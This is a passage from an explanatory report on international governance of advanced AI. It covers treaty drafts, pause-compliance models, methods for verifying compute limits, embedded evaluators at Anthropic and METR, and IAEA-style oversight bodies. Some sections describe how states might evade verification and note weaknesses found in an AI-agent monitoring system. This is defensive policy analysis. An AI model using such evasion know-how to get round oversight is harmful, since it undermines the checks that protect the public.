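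Enforcement is weakest against the two founders, the United States and China. The council has to agree unanimously before it orders a surprise inspection or finds that a member broke the rules, so either founder could block a case against itself. A member can take a Protective Action without permission, and the council reviews it afterward. If one founder cheated, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services, sanctions and ultimately armed forces.

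A member may leave with 12 months' notice but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. One stronger option they mention is for the United States and China to install kill switches in each other's chip clusters.

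### Stages and conditions for ending the halt

Because no government was ready to sign such a treaty, Scher and colleagues sketched a path in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare principles, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance.
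3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Developers build superintelligence with the solutions.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of proven success in alignment research, a consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, and the council would have to agree that they were met. Either founder could therefore prolong the halt, although the other could respond by withdrawing.

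### How the draft could fail

Scher and colleagues expect the main threats to come from countries outside the treaty and from secret state projects inside it. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to choose between the risk that it would succeed and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

The draft also leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a government that openly broke the treaty could develop advanced AI quickly. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, this might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. New methods that need far less compute would also weaken the treaty. Even if the treaty worked, it would delay useful technology, require the United States to give up its lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

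The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem capable of speeding up AI research by much. That assumption already looks out of date, since Amodei wrote a year later that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen. A treaty signed now would probably have to control what models do as well as how developers train them, which Scher and colleagues thought might be impossible.

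### The verified slowdown

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a deal, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute and lets inspectors count its chips.

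Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A would let AI advance a long way first. The plan, as quoted in Axios' *First look*, aims for companies in several countries to be "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants the companies to publish everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work. Even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

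In *Executive summary*, the group argues against a permanent halt because it would probably collapse within years or decades. The race would then resume, perhaps in worse circumstances, and the longer a halt lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk but still be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early if they turned out to be wrong.

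*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how the two countries could see, and if necessary destroy, each other's compute, but not how they would decide what to allow. The MIRI draft includes a procedure for deciding this, but it requires unanimity, so a disagreement could end in deadlock.

The plan's supporters compare the threat to destroy compute with nuclear deterrence, but nuclear forces deter attacks because enough of them would survive a first strike to strike back. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centers instead give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis or after a false alarm. Friedman suggests smaller steps, such as advance notifications, shared tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, and crisis hotlines.

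### How long a paused leader stays ahead

A country that pauses alone stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader pauses, the follower learns less and less from it because there is less left to copy.

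Let *G* be the gap between them, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *d* the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. If *a* and *d* stay constant, the follower catches a halted leader after

ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d* months.

Suppose both countries were advancing by one unit a month, the follower was six units behind, and 80 percent of its progress came from copying. Then *a* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.8/6, or about 0.13. The formula gives 12 months, twice the original lead. A follower that copied nothing would need only six months.

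The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan took it and the six-month lead from AI Futures Project's judgments, then calculated the share of copying they implied. Nobody has measured that share directly.

### Democracies first, with export controls

Amodei's September plan puts coordination among democracies before a deal with authoritarian governments. Meanwhile, export controls would continue to keep advanced chips from China. The plan needs less trust than either treaty, and it could give democracies time to slow down safely if the controls hold China back.

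Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much these measures would delay a follower. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, adds 1.5 months to the 12-month catch-up time. Halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months. Protecting research methods from theft may therefore be as important as restricting chips, though the model compares a cut of a quarter with a cut of half and doesn't include the cost of either.

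The bigger worry is what happens if China keeps racing. Gan starts from AI Futures Project's pessimistic assumption that full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and adds a racing follower:

| What the leader does | Risk if danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
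| Limits its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

In the first column, two of the leader's safety rules make the world more dangerous. Both slow the leader most when its AI is most capable, so the follower catches up, leaving two very dangerous projects instead of one. AI Futures Project has proposed both kinds of rule for American developers. Gan's result suggests that these rules need a Chinese counterpart, or at least a design that spreads the delay more evenly. The second column is a reason not to rely on a coalition of democracies alone, because even a year's pause barely helps if China's project remains dangerous until it finishes.

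### Why a mutual pause becomes harder to keep

A mutual pause stops the follower from gaining on the leader, but it doesn't stop either country from buying chips. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and respond, even though the visible gap between their models hasn't changed.

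Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to comply. As in the two-company example, the payoffs are invented. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds. If its rival detects the advance in time, both end up racing. With a probability of detection *p*, complying is at least as good as cheating when

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

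which requires *p* to be at least 32 percent. As the response time shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to reach that figure. But neither will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, both conditions hold only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. That stops being true 18.9 months into the pause.

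| Assumption | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which both would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| A response takes one month to carry out | 7.9 months | 14.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | Never |

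Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable. Gan's simulation estimated a 32 percent reduction in risk, which Gan applied to an assumed 10 percent risk of catastrophe under cooperation. When monitoring costs half as much, the pause never becomes too expensive to police. The pause is due to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before both countries restarted.

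The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks as compute grows, the pause may hold only until month 12.4. All these dates fall well short of Plan A's five-year pause. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan's pause also begins at an earlier stage of AI development than Plan A's.

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a cheat would still have a 68 percent chance of success. Scher and colleagues want a treaty under which nobody ever cheats successfully. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for in Gan's example. A government that fears extinction might pay far more, but the payoffs in the example would then be different too.

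The MIRI draft partly addresses the shrinking response time by letting its council cap chip production. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but if the two countries stopped adding chips, the response time would stop shrinking. If a slowdown lets both keep building data centers, monitoring has to get cheaper or faster every year.

### How governments could lose the option

Gan's dates begin when two countries sign. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether an effective agreement will still be possible by the time they want one, and describes 15 developments that could prevent it:

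| Can governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; a new kind of AI or much greater gains from longer reasoning; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across scattered clusters; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
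| Possible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept verification; weak deterrence |

Most of the problems that governments could reverse are political, such as a president's refusal to accept inspectors, which a successor can overturn. The problems they almost certainly couldn't reverse are all technical, such as widespread knowledge of a better training method. Waiting for the right political moment is therefore risky, because irreversible technical problems could arise in the meantime.

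Creating a dangerous model matters so much because models are far easier to run than to train. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and nobody knows how a developer could prove to a rival government that it had deleted them all.

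Barnett doesn't say when the option will disappear, because nobody can recognize the point of no return in advance. Barnett recommends starting with measures that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few countries, and developing reliable ways to monitor how people use chips. Barnett co-wrote the MIRI draft and uses its requirements as the standard, so a government that accepted less certainty would have more time.

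### Where the two governments stand

The United States and China have moved further toward talking about AI accidents than toward limiting AI. Their September 2026 incident hotline resembles the second of Scher and colleagues' six stages. A hotline can keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it places no limits on AI development.

China officially favors cooperation. In 2025 it published a global action plan that called for countries to work together on developing and regulating AI, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank. This general call commits China to much less than opening its data centers to American inspectors would.

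The main American objection is that slowing down would let China take the lead. Trump put this most bluntly when he said that whoever wins AI wins. The National Institute for Public Policy similarly argues that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for its economy and armed forces. China could use the same argument to refuse a limit.

In Gan's formulas, control over advanced AI is worth four times as much to a government as everything else it gains by surviving. If it were worth eight times as much, both countries would stop complying around month 11 instead of month 18.9. A leader who thinks that the winner takes everything is therefore a poor partner for a long pause, even if that leader also fears a catastrophe.

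Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. That could happen after a serious accident, but an accident might also persuade each government that it can't risk letting the other control such powerful technology.

### Do the arms-control precedents fit?

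Supporters of a treaty point out that enemies have limited dangerous weapons before. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for almost every article, though they say these show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work.

| Precedent | What it supports | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Great powers scrapped some of their best warships | A navy can't copy a battleship or hide it on a hard drive |
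| NPT, 1970 | 191 parties accepted limits on nuclear weapons | India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and North Korea left |
| START I, 1991 | The United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections | Each kept up to 6,000 warheads, so a little cheating hardly mattered |
| Ban on blinding lasers | Governments prohibited the use of a new kind of weapon | It doesn't prevent anyone from developing or testing one |
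| Attacks on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 | States will use force to stop a weapons program | Neither target had nuclear weapons |

START is the best evidence that deep distrust doesn't rule out inspections, and both Barnett and Gan rely on it. It is weaker evidence that inspections would be enough for AI. The two superpowers could tolerate small violations because neither could win a nuclear war with a few extra missiles, but a single secret project might decide a race to superintelligence. The attacks on Iraq and Iran are the least reassuring comparison, because they are little help in predicting whether the United States or China would bomb the other's data centers.

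Skeptics can point out that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, even though the treaty had no end date. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose military secrets. Gan's model leaves out that risk, so governments may be less willing to accept monitoring than its results suggest.

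The 1963 test ban treaty may be the most realistic guide to a first agreement. Its negotiators left out underground nuclear tests because these were hard to detect. A similar AI treaty would cover large training runs and leave out most research, which is harder to observe. It would be easier to agree on than the MIRI draft, but better methods would soon let developers train more capable models within its limits.

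## Checking that limits are kept

Inspectors checking a limit on AI development need to find out where the chips are, what they are running, what research is under way, and whether the developer's account is true. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assumed a hard case in which the United States and China check each other and either might use a whole state's resources to cheat. They found that most technical methods still needed years of development, but that inspectors who can enter a data center can often do without them. The methods ready soonest therefore tend to be the most intrusive.

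### Where the chips are

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a developer breaking the limits may not need a large building that satellites or power companies would notice. But advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and inspectors can track them from there.

A register would begin with manufacturers reporting each new chip and its buyer. Owners would declare the chips they already have, and inspectors would visit to count them and install cameras so that none left unrecorded. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centers. Export controls make the job easier because they keep most chips in a few countries, so fewer governments have to consent. The main weakness is undeclared chips, including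 any smuggled before the register began.

Chips could also report their location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow down the area. The owner reveals only a rough location and doesn't have to let anyone in. But somebody who extracted the key could answer from a different place. Scher and Thiergart thought chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

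### What the chips are running

Inspectors can first exclude hardware that is useless for a large training run. American export controls already distinguish AI chips from others. Ignoring small data centers is riskier, because a developer might train one model across several sites with 5,000 chips each.

For the remaining chips, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". The owner logs what each chip did, and inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can. They then add up the chip-hours they couldn't confirm, and the data center passes if the total is too small for a forbidden training run.

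The most direct way to confirm an entry is to repeat the work. The owner hands over the code, the data and saved copies of the model from the start and end of the period, and the inspector reruns the work to check that the starting copy leads to the final one. This would expose a developer's most valuable secrets, so it would have to happen in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak them, which rival states would find very hard to arrange.

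Monitoring from outside reveals less. Training a model and running it for customers put different loads on chips, so inspectors might be able to tell them apart with a power meter, but a state could disguise one as the other. Inspectors would do better if they could briefly see the code, because they could then learn which power readings known kinds of work produce.

Limiting the connections between groups of chips looks more promising. When chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. A 500-token answer to a customer is about two kilobytes. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors allow each group of 128 chips an outside connection of one gigabit a second. A full exchange would take almost half an hour, while the same connection could carry around 30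 million tokens of text a second. The group could serve customers normally but would be poorly suited to joining a larger training run. Methods that let chips train with less communication would weaken the limit.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the log, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

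| Method | Readiness | What the owner gives up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Needs new rules but no new technology | Purchase records | Undeclared chips |
| Counting and cameras | Ready now | Access to the building | What the chips are doing |
| Location reports from chips | Design; needs more secure chips | Rough location | Older chips, and chips whose keys someone has stolen |
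| Re-running logged work | Idea, until rivals share a trusted data center | Code, data and model weights | Work on undeclared chips |
| Power monitoring | Meters exist, but can't reliably identify training | Very little | Disguised training |
| Limits on connections | Untested, but needs only minor changes to existing equipment | Physical access and some flexibility | Training that fits within one group or needs little communication |
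| Secure processor | Design | Some control over the chips | Chips without the processor |

### An example: 10,000 chips for 90 days

Suppose that a company declares a cluster of 10,000 H100s and that an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty. At its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the cluster could do 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, it does

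10,000 × (0.4 × 10¹⁵) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵.

A forbidden run would take 3.2 percent of the computing work in the log. Inspectors who tried to confirm the whole log would have to account for nearly 97 percent of that work before the remainder was too small to include a forbidden run.

Random checks need much less effort. Say the log has 9,000 entries, each covering 100 chips for one day, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. To hide a run of 10²⁴, the company has to falsify about 290 entries. After it hands in the log, inspectors give each entry the same chance, *s*, of a re-run. If a re-run always exposes a false entry, the chance that *k* false entries all escape is

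(1 − *s*)ᵏ.

When inspectors re-run 1 percent of the entries, 290 false ones escape with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁰, or about 5 percent. Other inspection rates leave room for more or less undeclared training:

| Share of entries that inspectors re-run | H100s they need for 90 days | Undeclared training with a 5% chance of escaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
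| 5% | 500 | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |

Spreading the run over a year or over several declared clusters would not help the company if inspectors checked all of them at the same rate, because its chance of escaping detection depends on the total number of false entries. Deterrence might require fewer checks. With the payoffs Gan invented for two rival states, a 32 percent chance of detection made cheating unprofitable, and inspectors could reach that by re-running 0.13 percent of the entries.

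The calculation makes the inspectors' job look easier than it would be. Repeating a computation on AI chips often gives slightly different numbers, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance. If one honest entry in 100 still looked false, a 1 percent sample would produce about one false alarm every 90 days. Inspectors also have no computation to re-run for time that the company logs as idle, and 3.2 percent of idle time would be enough for the whole forbidden run. They would need power readings or something similar to confirm that the chips were idle.

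Undeclared chips are a more serious problem. About 320 H100s outside the register could finish the same run in 90 days, and OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Even if the random checks worked perfectly, the agreement would still fail if the register missed one chip in several thousand. A higher ceiling is much easier to enforce, since a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 hidden chips.

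### What research is under way

The MIRI draft also restricts research, which leaves fewer traces than large training runs do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to come up with about half of these methods. Eight H100s draw roughly as much power as a home charger for an electric car, and Scher knew of no way to find every such cluster.

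Researchers become easier to detect as they get closer to a useful result. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually has to test its ideas on more chips. The necessary skills are also rare. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. If governments made the research illegal, most of these people would presumably obey, and investors would leave. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level but calls the figure speculative.

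AI systems that do research change the inspector's task. They are easier to copy and hide than human experts, and a secret project that has them needs only chips. But reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer objections than reading everything a person writes.

Scher lists 28 methods that might help, some of which only discourage violations. The best ones for known companies are automated. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only whether it found forbidden research, which would keep the rest secret from human inspectors. Someone would still have to make sure the company submitted all its code and the reviewing system was competent and hard to fool. Other programs could check AI models' prompts and outputs for signs of forbidden research.

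Scher also recommends reviewing large training runs for methods that nobody knew before the agreement. A secret project might discover a better method on a few hidden chips and then try to use it on a big, monitored cluster. The review would catch the method then, but not if the project had enough hidden chips to train the model elsewhere.

| Method | Readiness | Cost in intrusion or secrecy | What it misses |
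|---|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Companies use similar tools to find bugs | A program reads all the company's code | Code the company keeps elsewhere |
| Monitoring the use of AI models | Companies do this to prevent misuse, but can't yet prove to outsiders that it covers everything | Users' privacy | Unmonitored chips and disguised requests |
| Review of large training runs | Idea | The company's training methods | Training on hidden chips |
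| Registration of research plans | Exists in medicine | Plans become known to inspectors, and work may be delayed | Deliberate cheating |
| Tests for unexplained gains in capability | Tests exist, but nobody can predict precisely what a model should score | Access to the models | Models that inspectors never see |

A government could misuse nearly all of these powers. Scher warns of political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and leaks of sensitive information, and considers whistleblower programs among the least dangerous methods.

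### Whether the developer is telling the truth

Whistleblowers and intelligence services are probably the best way to find a secret project. America's financial regulator, the SEC, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar program for AI would need no new technology. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, as well as asylum for people who report their own government and for their families.

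The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 300 staff had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be about a 95 percent chance of at least one report. With ten staff, the chance would be about 10 percent. These figures are illustrative, since people who fear the same government don't decide independently. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, and whistleblowing will become less reliable.

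Inspectors can also interview researchers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. An official from the researcher's own country could attend to prevent abuse, though the researcher might then be less willing to talk. The convention also lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No member has used this right, so nobody knows how well it would work against a great power. Lie detector results are even weaker evidence. The CIA requires the tests for its staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

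A cheaper method is to require several employees from different divisions to regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. A company determined to lie could find people to sign. The statement would be more credible if lying were a crime, as it can be for American executives who certify false financial reports.

Inspectors who test a model's abilities have to know that the developer has given them the right model. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a protected area that neither the inspectors nor the developer can look into. Both sides approve the code, and the chip confirms that the weights match those of the model the company uses. Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips might not withstand an attack by a state. Even a secure chip would only prove which model the inspectors had tested, so they would still need tests that measured the right things.

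### What embedded evaluators do

Amodei compared embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access inside a developer, to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Similarly, America's nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company invited them.

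Ordinary testing before a release gives outsiders much less to work with. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten business days to run its own tests on the model. METR was not paid for the work. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

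An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions and talk to its employees, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. Such access matters most for limits on internal use. To check a waiting period, for instance, an evaluator has to know when a new model became available inside the company and what employees then used it for, neither of which the public can see.

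Evaluators also need expertise and independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. There are still no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay evaluators. In June, Anthropic had proposed that governments and industry set such standards and make sure evaluators have enough money.

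### What has happened since September 2026

Six days after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, the company announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so its independence will be harder to establish than a nonprofit's.

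On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without the company's approval, but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic was also working with another evaluator, SecureBio, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

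Other developers have given outsiders deeper access for short periods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In October, METR's *Updates* described a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found several new weaknesses in it.

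### What METR found, and what it couldn't show

The best evidence on what deep access can achieve comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR began the 11-week study in August, before Amodei's commitment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw internal performance data, training compute and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

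The access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company believed internally. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup of the company's research at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

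METR had already disagreed publicly with Anthropic in May, when it concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the same kind of risk (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because it was small. These reviews suggest that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticize it.

Readers, however, have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a removal affected its conclusions but couldn't reveal what was missing. METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration was tentative even with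 the full evidence, and nobody outside the two organizations can properly check it.

Evaluators who know several companies' secrets also become a target for thieves. METR sorts confidential information into six levels and limits who can see the most sensitive (METR, 2026). It had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

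Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, has since tried to see the missing evidence. He asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November, and the company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the removals made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic says it withheld the evidence because rivals could use it, but that is a weaker argument against showing it privately to a committee that doesn't build AI.

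## Building an oversight body

Byrne had to ask Anthropic for evidence that a public inspector could have demanded. Giving inspectors that right in several countries requires an institution, and its founders must choose its job before they can settle its powers, members and budget. Most proposals cite an existing body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the bodies they cite do very different work.

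### Six jobs and their usual models

| Job | Usual model | How the model works | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Experts assess research, and governments approve the summaries | AI changes faster, and companies keep much of the evidence secret |
| Setting standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | 193 states agree on minimum safety standards | Engineers know how to make an aircraft safe, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe |
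| Licensing | US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The agency certifies a design before it carries passengers | An aircraft can't behave better because someone is testing it |
| Inspecting | IAEA | Inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material | A thief can copy a model, but nobody can copy uranium |
| Running a joint laboratory | CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva | States share the cost and publish the results | CERN has no commercial rivals, and publishing AI methods could be dangerous |
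| Sharing benefits | The IAEA's technical cooperation program | Poorer states get help with nuclear medicine, farming and power | A copied model is much harder to supervise than a reactor |

A scientific panel needs less power than any other kind of oversight body, but it has to work quickly. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. An AI panel that finished a cycle of that length in 2026 would have started it in 2019 or 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

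A licensing agency needs staff who understand the product as well as its makers do. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator might depend even more on developers, because developers employ most of the experts.

A joint laboratory could replace the race with a single project. But it would start out behind the companies unless governments closed them or took them over, which nobody had to do to create CERN.

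Sharing a technology's benefits can also spread its dangers. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. An AI body could reduce this risk by offering poorer countries a monitored service instead of a model's weights.

Some of an oversight body's jobs conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. An AI agency with its own laboratory would likewise have a reason to be lenient with itself and strict with competitors.

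### How the IAEA works

The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, lets the agency inspect a country only with that country's consent. Most countries gave their consent through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Each member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement that covers all its nuclear material. The five recognized nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would leave out the United States and China, where inspections matter most.

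Nuclear safeguards are a kind of accounting. A state declares how much material it has at each site. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. They aim to detect such a loss within a month for material that is nearly ready for a weapon, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

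An AI agreement would need the same two numbers, an amount and a deadline. The MIRI draft treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 29,000 H100-days of computing. A cluster of 320 H100s would take 90 days to reach that cap, and a cluster of 2,900 would take ten. Inspectors would therefore have to check large clusters much more often than small ones, or monitor them continuously.

Accounting for declared nuclear material can't reveal what a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear industry, including some research, and admit inspectors to more places at short notice.

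When inspectors find a breach, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The board tells the offender to comply and informs the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also withdraw technical help and recommend suspending the state's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where every member has a vote. The board can't impose a fine or send inspectors into a building by force. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China are both permanent members, so if an AI agency used the same procedure, either could veto sanctions against itself.

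The procedure is also slow. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002, the board formally found a breach in September 2005, and the Security Council ordered its first sanctions in December 2006. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would increase about a thousandfold over the same length of time.

### The Baruch Plan

The IAEA is a modest version of an earlier proposal. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work in the world, beginning with the uranium mines. It would license and inspect all other nuclear work, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

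The Soviet Union objected to the sequence because it would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own program while the Americans still had their bombs. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first, working out the controls later and keeping the veto. That July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviets. They tested their own bomb in August 1949.

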